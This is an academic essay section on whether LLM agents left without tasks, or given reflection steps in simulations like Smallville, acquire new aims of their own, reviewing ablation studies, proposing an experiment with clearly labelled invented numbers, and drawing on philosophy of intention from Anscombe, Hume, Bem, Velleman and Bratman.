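In the lecture slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) summarised the setup as having no task, goal or audience, so that "whatever emerges comes from the model". This is too strong, because the system prompt describes an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" that must choose what to explore, which is a persona, although a very short one. O3-B's first objective repeats the words "continuous exploration", and the knowledge base resembles the prompt's "database of memories". The prompt also describes the agent as existing in cycles and writing notes to itself, which gives the agent useful material if it starts to philosophise about its own nature.

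In some runs the operator also contributed. The agent Gemini-B began by asking about its purpose. The operator told it that its function was unguided exploration, meant to show "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". Gemini-B then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator approved its definition of the word and later gave it examples. On the scale used here, this looks like an aim adopted from a person.

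Gemini-B then tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start its ninth cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it started by reading its description of itself. This experiment was more its own idea, although it grew out of the conversation about emergence. The operator also redirected the first Opus run by questioning a connection it had drawn to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The agent then turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories.

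To test how much the conversations mattered, Szeider ran the same six models another eighteen times without the message tool. Self-inquiry disappeared, and the runs that had shown it before now fell into the other two patterns. This suggests that self-inquiry depended on conversation, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because there were only four original cases and self-inquiry was the hardest pattern to recognise. Language models classifying the transcripts identified it correctly only 45.8% of the time, often confusing it with conceptualisation, compared with 97.6% for systematic production.

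None of this explains why the models differed. They all started from the same prompt, so the model must have contributed something. To measure the prompt's contribution, researchers would need to keep the model and the software the same and change the prompt, for instance by describing the agent as designed for rest.

### Agents that do nothing

Other experiments suggest that a model without an assigned task doesn't always choose one. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) compared ten models under prompts as short as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." In nearly empty folders, only 16.0% of the runs produced a file or a self-chosen task. When the folders contained realistic public-service records, such as city budget proposals with reviews still pending, the share was 18.7%. In 80.3% of the runs with records, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached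 the turn or time limit.

Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both studies. In Szeider's experiment it pursued an inquiry in all three runs, but in the nearly empty folders it produced a file or a task of its own in only 10.7% of runs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kozachek and Srivastava would count an agent that spent its time philosophising as unproductive. Their agents could also end a run early, while Szeider's software always started another cycle. Even so, the difference suggests that "left alone" shouldn't be treated as a single condition, since the software around the model may matter as much as the absence of a task.

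One explanation for the inactivity is that the agents lacked instructions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs with records, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, which it had no way to request. A model trained to help people may expect someone else to supply the task. High activity isn't necessarily a sign of purpose either. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced something in 90% of runs with records, but in about half of all runs with records it wrote only boilerplate.

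*OpenLife* (2026) describes a similar limit in a community of agents that ran for longer and talked to people and each other. The agents developed more distinct concerns over time but rarely started anything themselves.

### A treasure in an empty field

Conversation can give agents an aim that none of them had at the start. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All used the same small model, Llama 2, and started with no personality or memories, so they differed only in their names and positions. At each of 100 steps, the model generated a message from each agent to any others nearby, then a summary of the situation that served as the agent's memory, and finally a move.

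In its summary after the first step, Agent 0 had no "specific goal or objective at this time". In its summary after the last step, ten agents were "forming an alliance to find a hidden treasure". The grid contained no treasure. The idea first appeared at step 10, in a message from Agent 0 that suggested working together to find "the hidden treasure or secret". Six steps later, Agent 0 told the others about trees that formed a pattern like a map, though the grid had no trees either. By the end, it was offering to lead an investigation of the trees.

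The treasure is a clear case of unsourced content. Investigating the trees would be a derived means, and any agent that joined the hunt after hearing about it would have an adopted aim. The model invented the treasure while writing a friendly message, and the memory summary only recorded it afterwards, just as a reflection might record that Isabella had welcomed a Shakespeare reading.

It is also doubtful that the treasure was an aim in the full sense, because the hunt organised what the agents wrote but perhaps not where they went. They mostly moved up and to the right, and did so about as much whether or not they could exchange messages. Takata and colleagues report nothing to suggest that the agents moved in search of treasure.

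The study mainly examined personality. Before the simulation, nine of the ten agents had the same type on a version of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, and afterwards the group had five types. Takata and colleagues also repeated the simulation ten times for each of several message ranges, including one at which no messages got through. The agents that could talk developed a wider variety of types than the isolated ones. This suggests that conversation influences how the agents answer questions about themselves, but their answers are weak evidence of what they would work towards.

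### Self-chosen tasks and lasting hobbies

Agents produce tasks more reliably when asked for them directly. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed an agent to propose its own task whenever the user gave it none. The agent used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and could read and write files. Over several runs it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for square numbers. The user had requested none of these, but Nachkov and colleagues point out that they are common exercises in the data on which such models train.

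Each task also ended when the agent had solved it, so none became an aim in the sense used here. The agent's notes determined what carried over to the next run. If it saved a result but not the task that produced it, it might propose the same task again. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted in the next run, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes much longer-lasting activities. Thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents each spent thirty hours alone on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the model's context, leaving only the agent's files. The agents had no task, but one file described them as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing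 whatever it wanted.

All thirteen agents started in the same state but went on to do different things. Some climbed hills or invented ball games. In each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, Agent 12 arranged the objects into a different figure, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat. At the start of a session, it reviewed a list of the figures it had already built and picked one that wasn't there.

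Drawing counts as an aim under the definition, because Agent 12 kept returning to it and planned its hours around it. The file about curiosity might explain the constant variety, but it doesn't mention drawing. I would call the aim unsourced, because an agent that only wanted to explore would be unlikely to spend twenty-five hours making pictures on the same patch of ground. A strict reader could still call drawing a specified form of exploring. Agent 12 was also the only agent that never recorded the technique for jumping onto platforms, so it had less to do than the others, which may help explain the hobby.

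The list that kept Agent 12 drawing was a record of past events. The instructions for this part of the memory told the agent to write down what it had done, not its plans or what it had learned. The agent does not seem to have needed a reflection that it was an artist.

Editing the memory could show whether Agent 12's list of drawings was essential. Cloos and colleagues tested skills this way. When they deleted every mention of a technique for making new blocks from one agent's files, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. The equivalent test for an aim would be to delete Agent 12's list and see whether it continued to draw.

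Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, swapped whole memories between agents in a society of fifty that had personas but no assigned goals. Giving an agent another's memory moved its measured behaviour about 60% of the way towards that agent's, and swapping personas had nearly the same effect. So an agent's own writing can shape its later behaviour about as much as the persona its designers wrote. The agents chose what to write in these memories, which may include conclusions as well as events, so the swap doesn't isolate the effect of reflection.

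### Asking for a plan and asking for an inference

Szeider's agents ended each cycle by reflecting and planning in the same note, whereas the reflection prompt in Smallville calls only for inferences. It is hard to answer a request for a plan without naming an intention, as with the request for tomorrow's status in the swine flu version of the town. The difference matters most when the records contain no aim. Suppose an agent has spent the morning walking around an empty field. The model can answer "What can you infer?" by saying that the agent walks a lot and has no obvious purpose, but to answer "What will you do next?" it has to supply an activity itself.

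The studies fit this account fairly well. After one step, the model correctly summarised Agent 0 as having no goal, and the treasure entered the summaries only after somebody had mentioned it. Nachkov and colleagues' agent had to name a task, and it did so even with very little history. But asking an agent for a decision doesn't guarantee one. One of Kozachek and Srivastava's prompts told the agent to explore and "decide what to do", and most runs under their open-ended prompts still achieved nothing.

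A plan is also likely to matter for less time than an inference. Eko, one of the island agents, would finish "Draw a butterfly" within the hour, but a reflection such as "Eko loves drawing" (an invented example) could matter for longer. Klaus's dedication could likewise outlast his paper. In Smallville, then, a new activity seems more likely to begin in a plan or a conversation than in a reflection, though a reflection may bring it back later.

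None of these experiments compares the two questions using the same model and the same records. That comparison would take little computation. A researcher could ask the model "What can you infer?" about each of a hundred agents' records, ask "What will you do next?" in a separate run, and count the aims in the answers that can't be traced to the records. Letting the agents continue from each set of answers would show which of those aims last.

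## What experiments that remove reflection show

An ablation experiment removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. Park and colleagues ran one on the Smallville agents and found that reflection made the agents' interview answers more believable. Later researchers have removed parts of similar systems and measured what the agents did, but they have seldom removed reflection. When they have, the agents usually had a task or objective from the start, so they had little opportunity to form a new aim.

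### Five sets of interview answers

The Smallville interviews took place at the end of the two-day simulation. The 25 questions covered an agent's knowledge of itself, its memories, its plans, its reactions to surprises such as a burning breakfast, and its reflections. For one reflection question, the agent had to say which recent acquaintance it would like to spend time with, and why.

Park and colleagues collected five sets of answers for each agent. The full system could read the observations, plans and reflections in the agent's memory stream. A second system couldn't read the reflections, a third could read neither reflections nor plans, and a fourth could read nothing in the memory stream. For the fifth set, they hired a crowdworker for each agent to watch a replay of its two days, look through its memory stream and answer in character. They intended the human answers as a basic standard,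 not the best a person could do, and had to replace four of the 25 sets.

One hundred evaluators then each watched a replay of a randomly chosen agent's life, saw the answers to one question from each group, and ranked the five versions from most to least believable. The middle column of the table gives the ratings that Park and colleagues calculated from these rankings. The last column converts the ratings to chances of winning, as explained below.

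| Version | Rating | Chance that the full system beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | |
| Without reflection | 26.88 | 69% |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory components | 21.21 | 93% |

The ratings come from TrueSkill, a generalisation of the Elo system for chess that Xbox Live has used to rank players. TrueSkill gives each competitor an estimated skill $\mu$ and a number $\sigma$ for how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that a competitor's performance varies around its skill from one contest to the next, with a spread $\beta$, and that the better performance wins. The probability that competitor 1 beats competitor 2 is then

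$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Park and colleagues don't give their value of $\beta$, so the last column of the table assumes TrueSkill's default of $25/6 \approx 4.17$. For the full system and the version without reflection, whose uncertainties are 0.72 and 0.69, this gives

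$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.01}{\sqrt{2(4.17)^2+0.72^2+0.69^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.50) \approx 0.69$$

An evaluator comparing only these two versions would prefer the full system about seven times in ten, which is a clear but not overwhelming advantage. For the largest gap in the table, the full system would have a 93% chance of being preferred. Park and colleagues describe that gap as eight standard deviations, which sounds much more dramatic and is harder to interpret. Those standard deviations measure uncertainty about the ratings, which shrinks as more evaluators take part, so they aren't a good guide to how different the answers were.

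The advantage from reflection is unlikely to be due to chance. Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. But the published ratings combine all five groups of questions, and one group tested the kind of judgement that reflections provide. An evaluator might have marked the version without reflection down for a weak answer about a friend even if its answer about the afternoon's plans was just as good. Separate ratings for the questions about plans would be better evidence about aims.

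### A birthday present for Wolfgang Schulz

The clearest example of what reflection added came when Maria Lopez was asked what she might get Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday. Without her reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, although the two had talked many times. With her reflections, she said he was interested in mathematical music composition and suggested books about it or special software.

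Here reflection produced a conclusion that Maria could use, but the aim of finding a present came from the interviewer, and the books were a means to it. The interest in composition was Wolfgang's, and nothing suggests that Maria came to share it. If she had started spending her evenings learning to compose, that would have been an adopted aim.

Park and colleagues use a similar example to explain why agents need reflection. Klaus Mueller was asked which one person he would spend an hour with. When he had only his observations, he chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met more often than anyone else, though only in passing. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria because they were both interested in research.

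This is closer to a change of aim, since Klaus now prefers different company. But his reason is the research he was already committed to, so the reflection extended an existing aim to a new choice. He also stated the preference only when asked, so we would need to see whether he set aside time for Maria unprompted.

### One history for every version

The main problem for a study of aims is that all the answers came from memories of a single simulation, which Park and colleagues ran with the full system. The ablation only hid some of those memories during the interviews, after the agents had reflected for two days. Those reflections could already have influenced what the agents planned, did and talked about.

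Suppose a reflection on the first evening gave Klaus a new interest in prisons, and he spent the second day reading about them. His memory would store the reading as observations, which the version without reflections could still consult. When interviewed, that version would mention his interest in prisons, just as the full system would. Comparing their answers would then show no effect of reflection, even though reflection had created the interest.

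Park and colleagues used one shared history because rerunning the town without reflection would have produced a different history and made the answers hard to compare. They add that their results probably understate the real differences, because the ablated agents would not have followed the same path. This is a sensible compromise for a study of believability, but an aim created by reflection would show up as this kind of divergence, which the design rules out.

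Believability is also an awkward measure of new aims, because a version that invented them could have lost points for it. The evaluators had watched Klaus spend two days on gentrification, so a wish to sail around the world would probably have seemed out of character. The 3.01-point gap is compatible with reflection creating no new aims, and it would be hard to read as evidence that reflection created many.

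### Reruns with a fixed objective

Experiments that measure actions avoid the problem of a shared history. An early example is Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent that fails a task writes down what went wrong and reads it before trying again. According to Du, Reflexion solved 91% of a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The agent did not choose the problems, so reflection could only help it find better ways to solve them.

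Telling an agent to reflect may matter less with newer models. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) compared two versions of an agent that sets up engineering simulations, only one of which was instructed to reflect on its files before running them. Both succeeded on 106 of 110 tasks. With only four failures to correct, the instruction had little room to help. Still, the paper's explanation that current models already reread and revise their work without being told to is plausible.

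If the Smallville ablation were repeated today, a model planning Klaus's day might conclude that he is devoted to research, even if the software never asks for or stores a reflection. Removing the reflection step would still test what stored reflections contribute, but the agents without that step might draw similar conclusions while doing other tasks.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed stored reflections from agents playing a donation game. In each round, the software pairs two agents at random, and one can accept a loss to give the other a larger gain. No pair meets twice, so generosity benefits the donor only if other agents hear about it. In the full system, the recipient publishes gossip about what the donor did. Each agent's prompt instructs it to maximise its own long-term return, and in a reflection step the model considers how to do this better.

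Gossip raised cooperation from 36% to 99% of rounds for agents using GPT-4o mini, and from 0% to 100% for agents using DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. These figures are averages over five runs with different random seeds. Reflection memory helped some weaker models but was not a main cause of cooperation. Because the agents played the games under each condition, these results are better evidence about behaviour than the Smallville interviews. But cooperation served an objective that was already in the prompt, so even a large effect of reflection would have been an effect on the means agents derived from that objective.

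Games also show that an agent's goals can change without affecting how well it does. In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues built agents for a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which players vote each other out. They added two modules to the Smallville design, one for setting goals each round and one for forming impressions of rivals. Each game had eight agents, two for each combination of modules. Over 23 games, the modules made no detectable difference to how long agents survived (p = 0.48), although agents that had them chose more varied actions and explored more.

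All of these agents could reflect, so the experiment doesn't show what reflection contributes. But it shows that the final score is a poor measure of what an agent was pursuing during the game. In another 17 games, three charismatic agents played against three aloof ones, and a charismatic agent won 82% of the time. The personas thus made a large difference to how well agents achieved an objective they all shared.

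A better measure is how agents spend their time. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's choices between outputs at each step of a Smallville-style simulation. Every agent had an explicit goal related to a social event, such as hosting a coffee tasting. After training, agents using one of the models spent 36% of their time coordinating the event, up from 8%. A similar shift after adding reflection would be good evidence that reflection had strengthened an aim.

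Gao and colleagues collected people's opinions of their agents' reflections but did not run the agents without reflection. For each output, annotators could choose one of three candidates or write their own. They wrote hundreds of their own lines of dialogue but no reflections. Their choice of reflection matched the model's favourite 47% of the time, when chance would give about 33%. Gao and colleagues attribute the agreement to the "relatively formulaic nature" of reflections. Formulaic sentences seem unlikely to introduce unusual aims. However, the annotators were also judging whether an output advanced the agent's assigned goal, so they had a reason to reject a reflection that led away from it.

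### City residents with free time

The simulated city residents in *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) have more freedom to decide what to do. The simulation's 3,000 agents live in the Tokyo area, and their plans leave some blocks of time open. When an open block begins, the model generates an intention for the agent, such as running errands near the station. At the end of the day, the model writes up to four reflections. Each describes a tendency, the situations it applies to, the evidence for it and what it implies for the agent's future behaviour. One might be that the agent prefers quiet restaurants after work.

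The model has more opportunity to introduce an aim when it is asked what a tendency implies for the future than when it is asked for insights, as in Smallville. But the software compares each reflection with earlier ones and doesn't store it separately if there is little evidence for it, which should filter out many one-off inventions. A language model rated the agents' routines as more human-like than those of six other systems. Bougie and colleagues attribute this partly to reflective memory, but they concede that each module's contribution is hard to isolate because so many modules interact. The systems also differ in many other ways.

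*CitySim* (2025), a simulator that CityReal builds on, removed several modules one at a time and scored how human-like the agents were. Removing long-term goals mainly hurt dialogue and movement around the city. Agents without personas did much worse on every measure and became bland and alike. This suggests that personas give agents much of their individual direction, but human-likeness scores have the same weakness as the believability rankings.

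*Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) describes a comparison better suited to studying change over time. It puts agents with and without a learning module through a long simulation modelled on the disruption of a pandemic. This can show whether agents adjust their behaviour as circumstances change. But an agent that learns to avoid crowds may still have the same aims, so the researchers would also have to examine the purpose of the new behaviour.

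### A simulation that ran out of projects

The closest published design is in *E2Sim*, by Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026). They simulated ten characters for sixty days, with six time slots per day, and saved the result. They then continued the saved simulation for fourteen days in several versions, one of which could not create new long-term goals.

In the full system, each character has a fixed aspiration, such as becoming a professor, and a changing list of goals that take several days or longer. In every time slot, the model can select one of these goals, propose a new one or select none. When the software blocked new goals, little changed at first because the characters still had old ones to work on. By the second week, they had no active project in 30% of time slots, compared with 1% in the full system. The average length of new sequences of related actions also fell from 8.7 actions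 to 2.0. A character called Mei, who had been arranging cover for people's breaks, ended up mostly taking breaks.

New goals therefore strongly affected what these characters did. It is less clear how new the goals were in the sense used here. If a character who hopes to become a professor starts another study, the study may only be a means to the professorship. The experiment also blocked goal creation but never removed reflection. Each version ran only once, so some of the difference could be chance, although a gap between 1% and 30% is hard to explain that way.

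One result supports the doubt about using believability as a measure. Gong and colleagues had a language model score how well changes in each character followed from past events. This score rose from 53.6 to 58.5 when new goals were blocked. Characters who start nothing new give a judge fewer changes to object to. If consistency had been the only measure, the loss of new projects would have looked like an improvement.

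Gong and colleagues also define a rate of "unsupported drift". A language model first decides whether a character's history gives a reason for some aspect of the character to change, then judges separately whether that aspect changed. Among cases with no reason for change, the rate is the share in which a substantial change happened. Unsupported drift is close to an unsourced aim, but the rate combines goals with interests, habits and ways of speaking.

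The judge may also be too strict. The rate was 61.5% in a baseline where a model simply wrote each day's actions. Either most things that should have stayed the same changed substantially, or the judge often missed the reasons for a change. Gong and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements that could settle this. A study of unsourced aims would need a more reliable way to find sources, especially if such aims are rare.

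### Tracing aims in copies of one town

A direct test would combine the saved simulation with a search for the source of each aim. Researchers would first run a town for two days in which agents observe, talk and plan but never reflect, and then save it. Excluding reflection matters because the agents' observations could otherwise contain traces of earlier conclusions, as in Smallville. The researchers would then make many copies of the saved town and run each for another fourteen days in one of three versions. In the first, agents reflect as usual. In the second, they never reflect. In the third, they get plain paraphrases of their memories wherever a reflection would have gone.

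The paraphrases control for repetition, since reflections also repeat things. Five extra sentences about Klaus's research make research more prominent in his memory, whatever they conclude. In the paraphrase version, the software would retrieve as many records and store as many sentences as it does with reflections, but the model could only reword what it read. If Klaus's plans changed just as much, repetition would be enough to explain the effect. Language models tend to broaden what they summarise, so someone would have to check the paraphrases against the originals. Storing exact copies would be a stricter control.

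Next, two coders who don't know which version they are looking at would list the aims in each agent's plans. They need a fixed rule, for example that an activity counts as an aim if it appears on at least five of the fourteen days and other parts of the plan serve it or make room for it. For each aim, they would look for a source in the persona and observations, then classify the aim using the six grades. They would not see reflections or paraphrases, because those would reveal the version.

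An invented aim soon leads to observations that seem to support it, so the coders should use only observations from before the first record that attributes the aim to the agent. Because the coders can't see the reflections, someone outside the coding team would have to read the complete memory and set the cut-off date.

Researchers should also keep every copy, however strangely it turns out. *IMPACT* (2026), a simulation of a household in Pompeii, reran the whole simulation for each condition, with five runs of the full system and two for each of two reduced versions. It left out other reduced versions because the planned sequence of events never finished, which made the runs hard to compare. That was reasonable for judging how well agents coordinate an event, but in a study of aims, a party that never happened because its host had taken up something else could be the most interesting result.

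### The test with invented numbers

Suppose each version runs in twenty copies of a town with 25 agents, and the coders get the results in this table. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Copies | Average unsourced aims per copy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections | 20 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrases | 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 20 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Each copy counts as one data point, because agents in the same town influence each other. If one agent invents a hidden treasure, ten may soon be looking for it. The standard error of the difference between two versions is

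$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{20}+\frac{1.5^2}{20}} \approx 0.47$$

Towns with reflection have 1.2 more unsourced aims than towns with neither reflection nor paraphrases (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 2.2). They have 1.0 more than towns with paraphrases (interval just above 0 to about 2.0). Towns with paraphrases have only 0.2 more than towns with neither, well within ordinary variation. These results would suggest that drawing inferences creates some aims that repetition doesn't, although the evidence against the paraphrase explanation would be weak. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one aim per town would require about 36 copies of each version.

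The comparison also helps avoid overestimating the effect of reflection. In this example, 1.8 unsourced aims per town appear without reflection, presumably because the model adds them while writing plans or conversations. Someone who read only the logs of the reflecting towns would find 3.0 such aims per town and might attribute them all to reflection, overstating its actual effect of 1.2 by a factor of two and a half.

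Comparing a single copy of each version would be of little use, because the difference between two copies would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 and the town without reflection would come out ahead more than a quarter of the time. The published accounts of Smallville also suggest that runs vary. In the example about choosing company, Klaus and Wolfgang only see each other in passing, but in Klaus's interview, Wolfgang has been helping him with his paper and has invited him to lunch. The two accounts may well come from different runs.

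Coding mistakes could also distort the results. If each agent has four aims, a town has a hundred. Coders who overlook the source of 2% of them would wrongly report about two aims per town as unsourced, enough to account for all the unsourced aims they found in the towns with neither reflections nor paraphrases. If the error rate is the same in every version, these mistakes cancel out when we compare averages. But reflection might make aims vaguer and therefore easier to match to some earlier record. Coders would then miss more of the truly unsourced aims in the reflecting towns, and the mistakes wouldn't cancel out.

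To check for this, researchers could plant some aims that have a known source and some that have none, then see how often the coders classify them correctly. Gong and colleagues tested their language-model judge similarly by corrupting some episodes, for example making a character forget a promise. For one baseline, the judge scored the original episode higher than the corrupted one about 90% of the time.

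The result should also show the same broad pattern with different random seeds, reworded prompts and other language models, as Taillandier and colleagues propose for exploratory simulations. Testing reworded prompts is particularly important here because a small change to the reflection prompt, such as asking what a conclusion means for tomorrow, might produce many more aims. If the effect appeared with only one wording, it would be a finding about that prompt rather than about reflection in general.

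The simulations need not be expensive. Gong and colleagues estimate that seven days with ten characters cost \$6.83 in model fees, or about ten cents per character per day. At that rate, sixty copies of a 25-agent town would cost about \$2,000 for fourteen days, though Smallville's much more detailed plans would cost more. Coding might be the larger expense. If two coders each traced all 6,000 aims in those sixty towns at five minutes per aim, they would need a thousand hours in total.

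No published study appears to have carried out this test. Gong and colleagues came closest. They continued a saved simulation and measured how new goals changed what the characters did. To run the test, they would need to add a reflection step that they could switch off, run many copies of each version and trace the goals to their sources. Zhu and colleagues removed reflection and repeated their games, but their agents had a fixed objective. An easy first step would be to add a third group to the swine flu experiment by Choi and colleagues, made up of agents that read the news but don't reflect on it.

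## Whether a description of oneself can work as a goal

In a planning prompt, the statement "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification" works much like a goal, although it looks like a belief because it can be true or false.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a way to tell a description from a goal. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both lists say butter and the man has bought margarine. The detective should correct his list, but it would be absurd for the man to correct his, because his mistake was in the shopping. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire or intention moves someone to change the world.

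Suppose Klaus hardly opens a book for a week. If the sentence about his dedication is a belief, it should be revised, and if it is a goal, he should study more the next week. Smallville's software never edits old reflections, so the sentence stays the same and makes Klaus more likely to go to the library whenever the software retrieves it. In this respect it resembles the shopper's list. However, the model may write a new reflection that Klaus has lost interest. The software might then put that reflection in the prompt instead of the old one, which is a little like revising a belief.

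### Hume and the missing desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who learns of a bakery round the corner will go there only if she wants bread. According to the modern Humean view, every action needs a desire as well as a belief, and reasoning from beliefs alone can't make someone want something for its own sake.

This supports a simple argument that reflections only restate old aims. When Klaus reflects, he draws conclusions from records of what he has done. If the records are beliefs, so are the conclusions, and any end in his plans must come from somewhere else, most likely his persona. Klaus could then learn from a reflection what he already wants, or find a means to it, but he couldn't get a new end from it.

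It is hard to find the desire that would lead Klaus to spend a morning reading because a sentence describes him as dedicated. His persona description probably doesn't include a desire to behave as a dedicated researcher would. The model has learned from its training how such people spend their days, and it continues his plan accordingly. A Humean could treat this tendency as a standing desire to stay in character, with the reflection supplying a belief about what the character is.

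But a desire to stay in character would cover too much. If the model wrote that Klaus longed to sail around the world, sailing lessons would become a means to staying in character, and by the same reasoning no aim could be new. The baseline for new aims leaves out the model's training for this reason. Hume's argument therefore shows that a reflection needs something else to turn it into action, but it doesn't show that the aim described in the reflection was already in Klaus's records.

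Park and colleagues give a different reason for doubt when they state that the agents' behaviours do not imply genuine agency. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters, which only have to seem believable. If Klaus isn't really an agent, perhaps a reflection can't create aims for him, but then his persona didn't give him any to restate either. Under the definition used here, a character's aims depend only on what its plans are repeatedly organised around. A cartoon character can have an ambition in this sense, and we can check whether it was there in the first scene or appeared halfway through the film.

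### Learning one's attitudes from one's conduct

The psychologist Daryl Bem's *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) is the best starting point for the view that reflections create new aims. It proposes that people partly learn their own attitudes by observing what they do and in what circumstances. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he supposes so, since he is always eating it. The weaker a person's inner evidence, the more he has to rely on the evidence an outsider would use. Klaus is an extreme case, because the model has no boredom or excitement of his to draw on and has to infer his attitudes from text.

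Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, and some then received either \$1 or \$20 for telling the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated their enjoyment from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 for a control group that told no lie, −0.05 for the \$20 group and +1.35 for the \$1 group. Festinger and Carlsmith thought the students paid \$1 changed their attitude to ease their discomfort about lying. Bem argued that these students saw themselves praising the tasks for almost nothing and concluded that they must have liked them.

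If Bem is right, the students' inference created an attitude rather than uncovering one, since the control group's ratings suggest that hardly anyone had enjoyed themselves. In the same way, a mistaken reflection about Klaus's hours in the library could give him an enthusiasm that nothing in his records established.

But Bem's theory also gives a reason not to infer dedication from those hours. The students who received \$20 could attribute their praise to the money, so they did not need to conclude that they liked the tasks. Klaus's deadline could explain his reading in the same way. Whether the model takes the deadline into account depends partly on retrieval, because a list of statements may include the reading but leave out the deadline. A researcher could test the deadline's effect by giving the model the same list with and without it and comparing how often the model infers dedication.

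A new attitude is still not an aim. *Attribution Versus Persuasion as a Means for Modifying Behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975) comes closer to showing that a description can direct conduct. Adults repeatedly told some fifth-grade children that they were tidy and told others that they ought to be. The children who were told they were tidy littered less afterwards than those who were told they ought to be, and the effect lasted longer. But they may have wanted to live up to the praise, in which case a Humean could still explain the change by a desire.

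### Acting in character

The philosopher J. David Velleman explains how a self-description could work as a goal. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who realises that he doesn't know what he is doing and stops until he can work it out. Velleman concludes that people want to understand their own conduct and therefore tend to do things that make sense to them. If I expect to go to the library, going there makes more sense to me than going somewhere else, so my expectation helps make itself true. Velleman thinks an intention is a belief of this kind.

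The theory fits Smallville's planning prompt fairly well. The model has to write a day that makes sense for the person in the summary description, and three hours of reading make sense for a dedicated researcher like Klaus. Training the model to write plausible continuations has a similar effect to giving it a desire to understand Klaus, so we don't need to assume it has one.

Velleman's view is compatible with much of Hume's, because the desire for self-understanding still provides the motivation. But the same desire can lead to different behavior when a person's view of himself changes. If Klaus saw himself as a researcher in general, he could move from studying gentrification to studying prisons without acquiring a new basic desire.

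On Velleman's account, though, wildly new aims are less likely. A longing to sail wouldn't explain two days spent in the library, so a model writing a coherent reflection would probably leave it out. But if the longing did get into Klaus's summary, a plan without any sailing would then seem out of character.

### Noticing a habit and making a commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are distinct from beliefs and desires. I may predict that I will spend Friday evening in the library because I always do, without having decided to go. On his account, an intention settles what I will do so that I don't keep reopening the question, prompts me to work out the means, and rules out conflicting options.

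For example, Maria Lopez invited Klaus to the Valentine's Day party the evening before, and he accepted. Both were at Hobbs Cafe when it began at five. Accepting the invitation settled where he would be and when. His dedication to research didn't settle anything that specific, because a dedicated student can go to a party and study the next morning. By Bratman's standard, the reflection only describes a pattern or gives a reason for choosing one activity over another, and Klaus makes a commitment when he plans a time to read.

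Bratman also recognises general policies, such as always wearing a seat belt, so a commitment need not have a date. A reflection that Klaus studies every weekday could work as a policy if the software treated it as one. To test this, a user could make the library desks unusable and see what Klaus does. Users of Smallville can change an object's state by typing a sentence, and when a user made Isabella's shower leak, she fetched tools and tried to repair it. Klaus should look for another desk if the reflection works as a commitment, whereas a record of habit would not particularly lead the model to find him one. His deadline could also make him look for another desk, so the test would need two copies of Klaus, one of them without the reflection.

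### One sentence in two roles

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account of language agents, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), applies directly to Smallville. They define a language agent as a system that repeatedly calls a language model and stores sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Which of these a sentence is depends on how the program uses it to determine the agent's actions, not on its grammar. They say their argument doesn't require these agents to have real mental states, although they are sympathetic to the idea that the agents might.

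This suggests that the sentence about Klaus's dedication works as a belief when Maria asks what he is studying, and as something close to a desire when the software puts it at the top of his planning prompt. Its use as a belief doesn't show that using it for planning is harmless.

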